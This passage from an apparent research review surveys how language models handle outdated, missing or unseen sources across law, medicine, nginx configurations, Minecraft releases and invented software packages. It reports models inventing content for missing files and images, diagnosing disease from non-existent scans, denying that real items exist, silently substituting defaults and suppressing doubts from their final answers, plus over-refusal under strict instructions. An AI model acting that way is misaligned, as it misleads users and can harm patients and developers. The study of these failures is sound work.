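More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 on old-law cases at every effort level. It helped more to instruct models to consider the timing of events and whether the law applied retroactively, without saying which law to choose. At high effort, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.135 to 0.474 and GPT-5.4 from 0.237 to 0.416. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.113.

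These gains should be read with caution because Huang and colleagues tested the reminder only on old-law cases. A model that became more likely to cite old statutes regardless of the case would improve on those and get worse on new-law cases. Their supplementary results for later models may show such a trade-off. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.124 on old-law cases and 0.788 on new-law cases. At medium effort, it scored 0.410 and 0.682. Claude Opus 5.5 scored around 0.3 on old-law cases and 0.7 on new-law cases at every effort level. The newer models have narrowed the gap considerably, but every configuration still did worse on old-law cases.

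### Recalling which version was in force

Choosing between two named laws is easier than recalling a statute's whole history of amendments. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this recall with three tasks on Chinese statutes. Models had to say when a particular version took effect, which version was in force on a given date, and whether a particular version was in force on a given date. For example, the 2009 amendment of the Arbitration Law took effect on 27 August 2009, so the original version still applied on 2 March 1998.

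Gemini 3 Flash did best of the eight models at giving the right effective date, with 88 per cent correct. None did much better than 60 per cent at naming the version in force. Extended reasoning helped some weaker models with that task, raising DeepSeek V4 Flash from 45.6 to 57.7 per cent, but made little difference to the two strongest. GPT-5.4 went from 60.0 to 58.6 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash from 59.5 to 60.6. Both gained far more on the yes-or-no check, where GPT-5.4 rose from 67 to 91 per cent. This may be because a model can work out whether a version applied from a date it remembers, but has to recall the amendment itself to name the version.

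On average, 85 per cent of the models' errors gave the correct statute title with a wrong or missing version label. GPT-5.4 mostly left the label out, while LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal text, mostly added labels to statutes that had none. Some of the omissions may reflect formatting, but the instructions treated a title without a label as the original version, so a reader who followed them would have opened the wrong text. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 omitted fewer labels and invented more, while LegalOne-8B omitted more and invented fewer.

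Given these results, a model that needs the law in force on 20 February 2025 should ask for it by that date rather than by the name of an amendment, because it may get the name wrong.

### Rebuilding a statute from its amendments

A user who looks for the source may return with an amending act instead of the statute. Such acts consist largely of editing instructions. The Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, for instance, specifies which word to replace in section 574b without printing the new section. Someone has to apply the instructions to the old text, which lawyers call consolidation.

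In France, only the original law and its successive amendments are authentic, and the consolidated text has no legal value. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) explains that most users, including lawyers, still treat the consolidated text as the law. Germany's government website offers current consolidated statutes but no archive of past versions, and its updates can be late. In *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) found that a data protection amendment in force since 14 May 2024 was still missing from the site's text on 30 July 2025. Courts can also rely on outdated rules. In October 2019 the Higher Administrative Court of Baden-Württemberg barred evening matches at a new football stadium in Freiburg because of noise limits that a more lenient regulation had replaced two years earlier.

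The same researchers tested whether GPT-4.1-mini could do the consolidation by giving it the existing text of a section and the amendment, then comparing its output with the official new version. Ignoring spacing, the output matched exactly for 50.3 per cent of 908 amended sections in four major codes. The rate was 75.9 per cent for the Criminal Code and 30.2 per cent for the Income Tax Act.

Chains of amendments were harder, because a later amendment may edit words that an earlier one inserted. If the model misapplies the earlier amendment, the later one has no text to edit. In 117 chains, averaging just under three amendments each, only 20.5 per cent of the final texts matched exactly.

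Standard measures of textual similarity stayed above 90 per cent on average for single amendments, but one wrong word can reverse a case. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the texts that did not match. In 36 of them, the error materially changed the section, for example by altering a threshold or an exception. Another 12 contained major changes, such as changing "may" to "must". Only 27 had errors that were cosmetic or left the meaning effectively unchanged. Most of the errors were easy to repair for someone who knew they were there, and 78 of the texts needed only local edits.

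The experiment used one small model from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini. The amendments came from PDF files of the gazette, whose columns were often scrambled during extraction, and the researchers blame this for much of the poor result on the Income Tax Act. Clean input can make a large difference. They cite a Japanese system from 2008 that worked from structured text and reached 99.5 per cent with sixteen hand-written patterns and no language model. A current frontier model with a clean copy of the amendment would probably do much better. Where a consolidated text for the right date exists, asking for it avoids the problem.

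A model may need two versions of a law to answer a question about a criminal sentence in Germany, because courts there must compare the law at the time of the offence with the law at the time of sentencing and apply the more lenient one.

### Revised medical guidance

Medical guidelines change much as statutes do. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline told doctors to consider sacituzumab govitecan for certain patients with advanced urothelial cancer. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that disease. A model that answers from memory of the 2024 edition could still recommend the drug and cite evidence that was sound at the time.

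Doctors normally want the latest guideline when treating a patient, but to review a past decision they may need the one that applied then. Models are much worse at recalling the older guideline. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where an old and a new guideline differ for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. GPT-5 answered 79.7 per cent correctly when asked about the new guideline and 37.7 per cent when asked about the old one. The better of two search tools raised its score on the old guideline to 51.9 per cent.

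Supplying the new guidance helps, but models don't always include all of it in their answers. In October 2026, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations (*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*). Each model received the earlier recommendation and supporting passages from the updated guideline, and had to write the recommendation that now applied. GPT-5 judged whether the answer reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision.

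The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0 per cent of its answers, was clinically correct in 91.6 per cent and included the whole revision in 77.9 per cent. For Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers studied in more detail, the figures were 90.8, 80.2 and 58.5 per cent. Larger models in the same family did better overall, but the gap between reflecting a change and applying it fully did not shrink significantly.

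Qwen3-4B wrongly kept superseded advice in 5.9 per cent of its answers, but more often it left out a condition, gave the recommendation the wrong strength or applied only part of the change. Telling the model to prioritise the updated evidence cut the superseded advice to 4.3 per cent but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. The prompt also asked for a concise recommendation, which may explain some of the omissions, but others were serious. Two surgeons reviewed 300 of the model's answers, a sample that included extra cases of the harder kinds of revision. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were also clinically wrong.

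## Artifacts the model has never seen

In most of the examples so far, the model had read some version of the text but answered from the wrong one. Sometimes it has read no version at all. The text might be a company's private configuration, a file the user mentions but the model never received, or the documentation for a release that came out after training ended. As with the housing cooperative's articles, the model can still put together a plausible answer from similar texts.

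A model that answers from memory about an artifact it has never seen may invent the missing content. It may also deny that the artifact exists merely because it has no memory of it, which is a *premise denial*. Or it may answer about something familiar, such as a product's default settings, without telling the user that it has switched. It should make a source request instead.

### A private configuration

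Suppose a company runs its website on nginx, a common web server. Customers complain that they can't upload large files, and an employee asks a model what the site's upload limit is.

The model can answer many questions about nginx upload limits from general knowledge. The `client_max_body_size` setting controls the maximum upload size. The default is 1 megabyte, and 0 removes the limit. nginx rejects larger uploads with error 413. Administrators can set the limit for the whole server, one site or a single path, and the most specific setting applies. All of this is in the public documentation and has stayed the same for many releases.

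Determining the actual limit requires the company's own files. An administrator may have raised the default, or chosen a different value for the path that handles uploads. Administrators also tend to split an nginx configuration across several files, so the main file may not contain the line that sets the limit. Even the complete files may not match the running server, because nginx keeps its old settings until someone reloads it. The application behind nginx may also have a lower limit.

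The most tempting wrong answer is that the site's limit is 1 megabyte. This gives nginx's default in place of the company's setting without saying so, and an employee who checks the documentation will find the same number. The model might also invent an answer, such as that the limit is 50 megabytes and the line is in the site's main block. If the employee asked about the limit in `upload-policy.conf`, the model could deny the premise and reply that nginx has no such file. nginx doesn't come with one, but an administrator can create a file with that name and have nginx load it.

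A better reply gives the employee something useful straight away by explaining the setting in a sentence and saying that the limit is 1 megabyte unless someone has changed it. It then asks for the output of `nginx -T`, which prints the main file and every file it loads. It should also ask which address customers upload to, because that determines which setting applies, and remind the employee to remove passwords and keys before pasting anything.

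Internal policies have no default, so the model can say less about them. If an employee asks how many days a year she may work from abroad, a model can explain that employers often cap this for tax and social-security reasons, but it can't supply her employer's number from memory. Answering "thirty days" would be an invention. Presenting what most employers allow as her employer's rule would be a substitution, and telling her that her employer has no such allowance would be a premise denial. The model should ask for the remote-work policy in force on her travel dates, since companies revise these documents too.

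### A file that never arrived

A tenant writes that he has attached his lease and asks whether clause 14 lets him sublet a room, but the upload has failed. A model might invent a clause 14 that requires the landlord's consent, which would sound right because many leases require it. It might deny that the lease has any clause on subletting. Or it might answer from the general law on subletting as if it had read the lease.

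This case ought to be easier than the others, because the model can check its context and find no lease there. It should tell the tenant with confidence that no file reached it, and ask them to upload the lease again or paste in clause 14. It shouldn't say that the tenant forgot to attach the file, because it has no way to tell whether that happened.

Even so, models often answer as if they had seen the missing material. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about images in 20 subject areas, without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time. With added instructions of a kind common in evaluations of such models, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

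The invented details were as specific as car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose non-existent medical images, repeating each request 200 times. It often gave a normal result or no diagnosis, but overall it diagnosed diseases more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photo failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

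A correct answer doesn't prove that the model saw the file. On six standard benchmarks of visual understanding, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when researchers withheld the images, because the models could infer many answers from the wording of the questions. A model could easily answer correctly about a lease it hasn't read, too. If most leases require consent for subletting, it will usually be right that clause 14 does, and the tenant will have no reason to suspect it hasn't read the lease until it gives a wrong answer.

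The evidence on missing documents is older. In *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025), one task asked models to explain how one article contradicted a second but supported a third, with one of the three missing. Another asked them to use an article to judge how well a response answered a query, with the article, the response or the query missing. The models should have noticed the gap and either asked about it or declined. The seven models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, gave a perfect response only 4 to 29 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the task. Some invented the missing article, sometimes calling it hypothetical. Others judged how well the response summarised the article instead of how well it answered the query.

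Anthropic now tests its models for what it calls input hallucinations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises the results for the company's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 500 prompts that have missing attachments or unfilled placeholders and another 500 that need tools the model doesn't have. In one of the reported results, 84.8 per cent of Mythos Preview's responses were free of these hallucinations. That is far better than the results in *Mirage*, but the prompts are different, so the figures don't show how much models have improved.

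Part of the explanation may be that language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on relevant parts of their input, and a gap contains nothing to draw on. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, AbsenceBench, in which inserting a visible marker at each gap restored much of the lost performance. That experiment tested text missing from a document rather than failed uploads, but it suggests a simple precaution. The application could add a line to the context whenever an upload fails. *Mirage* offers some support, reporting that GPT-5.1 scored lower on image questions when the prompt acknowledged that there was no image and asked for a guess. Asadi and colleagues interpret this as a switch to more conservative behaviour.

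The model may also receive only part of a file, which is harder for the user to notice. Many applications search a long attachment and pass the model only the passages that seem relevant. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which describes a system at a Japanese university hospital, rejects this method because the model might answer as if it had read the whole document. The hospital's system places either the full text of an attachment in the context or none of it, and if it places none, the model has to open the file with its tools. Extracting text from a scanned PDF produces nothing, so the system shows the model images of the pages instead. Otherwise, the user would see a successful upload while the model received an empty document.

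A model can still make this error when it has the complete file. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten vision models on pictures of familiar objects with an essential part removed, and they tended to report the part as present. One model cropped a picture to check for an aircraft's horizontal stabiliser. The crop clearly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model said the crop had cut it off. A model that treats an upload limit as part of every nginx configuration might likewise report one from a file that doesn't set it.

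### A release after the cutoff

The makers of the video game Minecraft keep adding items and creatures, which players document on a detailed wiki. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses that wiki to test how models handle a release they have never read about. It has 700 questions that a copy of the wiki from 31 March 2025 could answer and 300 about things whose pages players added later. Models could use their memory and, in some runs, search the old copy, but they never had access to the page they needed for the later questions. Something similar happens when a company's searchable archive is months behind its actual documents.

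One of the 300 questions is about copper horse armor, which first appeared on the wiki in July 2025 and gives a horse 4 armor points. Llama 3.3 70B, working from memory, made up a figure of 8. Qwen3 32B, which had searched the old wiki and reasoned before answering, said that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points. It then gave the figure for golden horse armor in case the player had meant that. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text it had found listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, and that it would need to know whether a copper kind existed. That reply is close to a source request, but it didn't ask for the armor's wiki page or the release notes for the player's version.

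A player holding copper horse armor will dismiss a claim that it doesn't exist. But as Thakur and colleagues point out, an AI agent that passes the claim along may have no way to detect that it was unfounded.

The table shows average results for 27 models. The researchers ran 13 of them both with and without thinking, which makes 40 configurations. A correct abstention states that the model doesn't have the answer, without denying that the thing exists.

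| | Correct abstentions on the 300 later questions | Premise denials on the same questions | Accuracy on the 700 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 17.1% | 32.4% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | 69.3% |

From memory alone, models attempted an answer about half the time, and they denied the premise about twice as often as they admitted ignorance. Some attempts were correct. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends in June 2024, scored 19.8 per cent on the later questions from memory. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to educated guessing, since new items often follow old rules. For instance, a new copper tool may accept the same enchantments as the iron one.

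A single search made models abstain much more often, probably because the results can show that something is missing, such as copper from a list of four horse armors. Further searches reversed part of this increase and barely improved accuracy on the answerable questions. For example, when GPT-OSS 120B answered from memory, it made up three varieties of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the old copy of the wiki was made. After one search, it correctly abstained. With further searches, it found the page on a different creature, the Magma Cube, wrote that this was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and listed its three sizes. The real Sulfur Cube has twelve varieties, which depend on the block it absorbs.

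The experiment can't show exactly why repeated searching hurt. More rounds meant more text as well as new queries, and between rounds the models were asked whether the text was sufficient to answer, which may have made them more likely to answer. The extra text may explain part of the effect. When 11 of the models received ten passages from a single search instead of five, their average abstention rate fell from 56.8 to 51.7 per cent. Background detail in the question had a similar effect. Most questions opened with a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, and removing it raised abstention for all ten models tested. Users who describe their project at length before asking about an unfamiliar release may also make a wrong answer more likely.

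A strict instruction to answer only from the retrieved text makes models decline too often. In a smaller test with six models and one retrieved passage per question, this instruction led them to decline 93 to 99 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but also 33 to 78 per cent of the answerable ones. The search had found the right passage for fewer than half of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the instruction had to decline many it could have answered from memory. Models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain showed a similar trade-off.

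### Why thinking led to more denials

*DeclineCraft* found that, without search, thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13 models that could run with thinking on or off, and raised it in none. Across paired answers to the same questions, thinking replaced an abstention with a premise denial in 372 cases and did the reverse in 51. Just over half of the abstentions that disappeared became denials, and the rest became attempted answers.

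Thakur and colleagues measured this shift but didn't test its cause. Qwen3 32B's answer about the horse armor suggests one. A model that has time to think can go through the horse armors it remembers, find that copper isn't among them and conclude that copper horse armor doesn't exist. That reasoning would be good if Minecraft had stopped changing, but it treats a list that was complete at the cutoff as complete today. The prompt included no warning that the game might contain newer items, and the researchers didn't test whether one would have helped. They note that on AbstentionBench, an earlier benchmark of unanswerable questions, models also abstained less after training for reasoning.

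With one search, thinking raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven. Denials still increased overall, but in several Qwen3 models thinking also prevented many attempted answers, perhaps because the models could check whether the retrieved pages covered the question.

Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how often it abstained. Larger models were more accurate on the answerable questions, so they knew more about Minecraft, but that knowledge doesn't help with an item added later and may even make a denial seem better founded. Newer models didn't do reliably better because some recent families, such as Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next, often denied that the item existed. With one search, Qwen3-Next abstained correctly on 13 per cent of the later questions, against 83 per cent for Gemma 4 31B without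 thinking. Counting denials as abstentions would have changed the findings on release date and thinking.

A comparison of 27 models could also miss a modest trend. The closed models it included were small or fast versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models now available.

### Names that refer to nothing

Sometimes a model has no memory of an artifact because the artifact doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 270 impossible programming requests and 91 solvable ones. Some of the impossible requests asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package, compiler option or library feature that the researchers had made up.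 Many of the solvable requests were worded almost identically to impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 138.

The models fabricated code or claims in 54 per cent of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent were sound answers, for example where a model corrected a misspelled package name and used the real package. Fabrication rates ranged from 23 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 90 per cent for CodeLlama 7B. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the solvable requests was a wrongful refusal.

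One request was for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent package said to be on npm, the public registry for JavaScript. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a set of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. This is dangerous because attackers can register packages under names that models tend to invent and wait for developers to install them.

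Size helped far more with some requests than with others. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained fabrications.

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but non-existent | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32 | 61 | 85 |

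Textbooks and papers explain why certain algorithms can't exist, so a larger model can learn that from its training data, but nobody writes that an invented name like `dotenv-vault-lite` doesn't exist. The smaller models ran in a compressed form that may have lowered their scores, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. But the two sizes of gpt-oss, which share a training recipe, showed the same pattern. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities and no better on plausible inventions.

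Models fabricated more often when a request was phrased as routine work. They did so 64 per cent of the time when asked for an example for internal documentation, compared with 43 to 44 per cent when the request came as a casual question or from someone learning the language. The gap of about 21 points is uncertain, with a plausible range of 8 to 34, because each request appeared in only one phrasing. The pattern is still worrying for coding agents, which get much of their work as routine tickets. Ordinary-looking names also led to more fabrication than names that looked wrong. Models fabricated in 94 per cent of responses about invented npm packages, but in only 14 per cent of those about misspelled real ones.

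About two-thirds of the fabrications came with no warning. In another 19 per cent, the model wrote that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues suggest that tools could hold back code whenever the model expresses such a doubt. That would also be a good time for the model to ask for the source, since it has already identified what it is unsure of. In 13 per cent, the model solved a different problem without saying so, and most of that code would run.

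MiniMax-M3, the model that fabricated least, never answered 28 of the 361 requests because it used up its output allowance on reasoning. Eight of those requests were solvable. With eight times the allowance, it finished 23 of the 28.

A model that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would do well on the invented packages in *Refusing the Impossible* but badly on real items in *DeclineCraft*, such as copper horse armor. From memory alone, a model can't tell a package that was never published from one that came out last month. The single wrongful refusal in *Refusing the Impossible* doesn't show that models would accept a real but unfamiliar package, because the solvable requests replaced the invented packages with existing ones and had no separate category for packages too new to be in the training data.

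Checking the registry would show whether a public package exists, but not whether it is the right one. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope. A package with that name exists, but it is a machine-learning tool from 2015, unrelated to oscilloscopes. Checking the public registry also can't rule out a private package. Companies write packages for their own use, and `dotenv-vault-lite` is a plausible name for one. A model that doesn't recognise the name should say so and ask for the package's documentation or a link to the registry the company uses. It should also warn the developer to check who published any public package of that name before installing it.

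## Whether a model can tell that its memory is unreliable

To know when to ask for a source, a model needs some sign that its memory may be wrong, such as an unfamiliar package name. But when a model has read a lot about an artifact and blended its versions, the question resembles thousands of others in its training data, so the model may get no such sign. Most methods for measuring a model's uncertainty are better at catching invented answers than answers that are correct for a different version.

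### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The confidence score that takes the least computation is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. A low average suggests that the model had several plausible ways to continue.

Averaging token probabilities hides version errors because so little of the answer is wrong. If every token in a 100-token reply to the tenant has a probability of 0.99, the average (a geometric mean) is also 0.99. If the model's choice between "letter" and "email" instead has a probability of 0.5, the average only falls to 0.983. Scoring that word alone would reveal the uncertainty, but someone first has to work out which word is decisive.

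A model can give a high probability to a wrong word. If most of what it has read about `torch.load` describes `weights_only` as off by default, it will probably give "off" a high probability even when the user names a PyTorch release in which the option is on by default.

### Stated confidence

Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. The P(True) method gives the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true, and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. Other tests let the model state whether it knows something.

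Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such declarations in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. One question asked for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offered four values. In a second form of the question, each value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. The researchers measured knowledge on 1,340 of these facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also scored the interest-rate questions so that always answering "no change" would earn no more than chance. Chance was about 27 per cent.

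GPT-5 picked the right value from a list for 76 per cent of these facts but claimed to know only 38 per cent of them. It was right on 95 per cent of the facts it claimed to know and 61 per cent of those it said it did not know. If it had asked for a source every time it said it did not know, most of its requests would have been unnecessary. This somewhat overstates the problem, since picking a value from a list is easier than recalling it.

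GPT-5 was much better than Llama 3.3 70B at recognising where its knowledge stopped. GPT-5's accuracy dropped after the third quarter of 2024, and it disclaimed knowledge of practically every fact from later periods. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it went on claiming knowledge of events up to early 2023.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence across several kinds of failure in more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were most confident in hallucinated answers, at 0.84 before reasoning about the question and 0.76 afterwards. They were least confident when their reasoning had gone wrong. A model that recalls the wrong version has little reasoning to get wrong, so it may well be about as confident as these models were in their hallucinated answers.

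### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that is making something up often gives a different answer each time. *Semantic entropy* measures this variation. Researchers ask the model the same question several times with some randomness, then group the answers by meaning, so that two wordings of the same claim count as one. The entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the groups, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

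Suppose a model answers the tenant's question ten times. Seven answers require a signed letter and three accept an email. The entropy is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3), or about 0.88 bits. It would be 1 bit if the answers split evenly and 0 if all ten agreed. (Some studies weight the groups by the model's own probabilities instead of counting answers, so their figures are on another scale.)

A score of 0.88 would be a good reason to check the statute, because it suggests that the model remembers both rules, but a score of 0 doesn't mean the answer can be trusted. If a model is asked ten times for the `weights_only` default in PyTorch 2.5 and ten times for the default in 2.6, and it answers "off" every time, the entropy is 0 for both versions, although "off" is right only for 2.5.

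Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's usual answer. The table shows how well different signals separated right answers from wrong ones when Llama 3.1 8B answered science questions. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row gives the result for a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

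| Signal | Errors that varied between samples | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly in the last column, because the researchers had selected those errors for being repeated. The other signals also got worse, which is more worrying. Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Across Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

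The study used trivia and science questions and doesn't establish what causes self-consistent errors. For versioned artifacts, an obvious candidate is repeated exposure to an old version. A model that has read the old tenancy rule in hundreds of commentaries will repeat that rule reliably. Agreement among its answers then measures how familiar it is with the artifact and can't show whether it has the right version.

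A second model could help detect errors. When Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too only 9.6 per cent of the time. Different models may share errors about versions more often, since they learn from the same tutorials and commentaries.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave the older of two facts by default, although it could demonstrably produce the newer one. Replacing the activations in a single layer changed the outdated answer in 72 to 85 per cent of these cases. A model may therefore have read the amendment to section 574b and still answer from the old wording.

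### Popularity and frequency of change

The subject of a question can also indicate whether a model's memory is reliable. Models tend to recall more about subjects that people write about often, so an application could rely on a model's memory for popular subjects and look up obscure ones. Wikipedia page views are a common measure of popularity. This approach fails when a popular artifact changes, because most of the writing about it may describe an older version. It also fails for private files, since the popularity of nginx has no bearing on whether the model has seen one company's nginx configuration.

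How often a fact changes looks like a better guide. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the two using 5,689 questions and three models with about 7 billion parameters. They used the number of edits to a fact's entry in Wikidata, a public database, to estimate how changeable the fact was. They then gave the models passages that stated a different answer and measured how much each passage shifted their responses.

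For Llama 2, this shift had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits, 0.10 with popularity and almost zero with semantic entropy. The model was somewhat less likely to accept a new answer about a fact that had changed often. The number of edits was the best predictor of the three, but it accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation. The experiment measured how models respond to a supplied text, so it doesn't show that edit counts can predict which remembered answers are wrong.

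Edit counts are also a rough measure of change. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original study's results but found that 1,369 of the 2,495 supposedly changing facts had an edit count of just 2. Some of these edits were probably corrections, and some of the questions, such as who directed a film, have answers that never change. Like the original study, the paper found no clear tendency for semantic entropy to be higher on changing facts.

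Dey and colleagues also used a second dataset, MULAN, which classifies facts by the kind of relationship they describe. The models were less accurate and less confident on its changeable facts. Llama 2's chat version gave the first word of its answer an average probability of 0.62 on these facts, compared with 0.76 on facts with a single permanent answer. Token probability is therefore somewhat useful for identifying changeable facts, though accuracy fell much more than confidence.

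A record of past changes can also mislead. The signature requirement in section 574b had stood for more than twenty years, so a system that looked at its history would have rated it very stable just before the legislature changed it.

### Reading the model's activations

A model's internal activations may contain information that its answer doesn't reveal. Researchers look for it by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a fact had changed since the model's training data ended. Their 3,511 questions asked who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year.

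The probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 across six models. Token entropy, semantic entropy and two existing probing methods built to detect falsehood scored between 0.49 and 0.57. Part of the probes' initial success came from relying on the year in the question, since only facts about recent years can have changed after the cutoff. Testing only on years after the cutoff removed this shortcut and lowered the scores by 0.07 on average.

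A model can't have learned about a change that happened after its training, so the probes must detect something in its activations that tends to accompany change, but it is unclear what. The researchers gave identical questions to pairs of models with different training cutoffs, and the probe almost always gave a higher score to the model that had missed the change, so the wording of the question can't be the whole explanation. But the probe reads the activations at the start of the model's answer, and the two models would often have been naming different people, so the scores may differ because the answers did.

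A more basic limit for versioned artifacts is that the probe is meant to detect facts that have changed since training. The study put outdated answers about years the training data covered in a separate category, and the probe gave them low scores, as intended. For example, Llama 2 named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when it already belonged to Sharp. The probe would presumably also give a low score to an answer that applies today's rule on blood samples to a police stop in March 2017. All six models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and none of the questions concerned code or law. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which for closed models usually only the developer has.

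### The knowledge cutoff as a cue

A model that can state its training cutoff correctly can treat its memory of anything later as unreliable. This rule is useful when the question gives a date, but models often get their own cutoff wrong. *LLMLagBench* lists a published cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, although the model itself gave April 2024. Its measured knowledge dropped off in two steps, around February 2023 and December 2024.

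A model can understate what it knows as well as overstate it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing about later events. It also notes that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The release date is a safer outer limit on that knowledge, since a model's weights normally stay fixed after release.

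A model may not know a version well even if it dates from before the model's training cutoff, because the model's knowledge of different sources can end at different times. *Dated Data* defines a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version the model knows best. The paper measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts the text, on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

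The RedPajama models had trained on a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they fitted the versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in their training data was from before 2023, mostly from old copies elsewhere on the web. Models trained on a dataset called the Pile, which included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, fitted that copy closely. When researchers removed the duplicates, models trained on the remaining data fitted an earlier version best.

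A model's knowledge can be more recent for some facts than for others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts and found that some answers were current as of the 2023 cutoff while others were years behind. A model could likewise recall a tax threshold from one year and a filing deadline from another.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

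A model may answer even when it has reason to doubt its memory. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions a model should decline. One dataset, FreshQA, covers current affairs. The researchers expected models to abstain on questions whose FreshQA answers changed between 28 October and 18 December 2024.

The more accurate models abstained less on these questions, but more on maths problems with missing information. The FreshQA test is demanding because nothing in a question shows whether its answer changed during those seven weeks. A model could do well only by being cautious about every question whose answer might have changed. The scoring was generous, though, because an approximate answer with a warning about the cutoff also counted as an abstention.

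Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24 per cent less on average across the benchmark than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. The researchers suspect that rewards for correct solutions train models to give definite answers. In Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test, thinking also reduced correct abstention when models had no search tool.

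In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, reasoned about maths problems that lacked necessary information. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", but in the main comparison the models abstained on only 17 to 54 per cent of the problems. On the rest, they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

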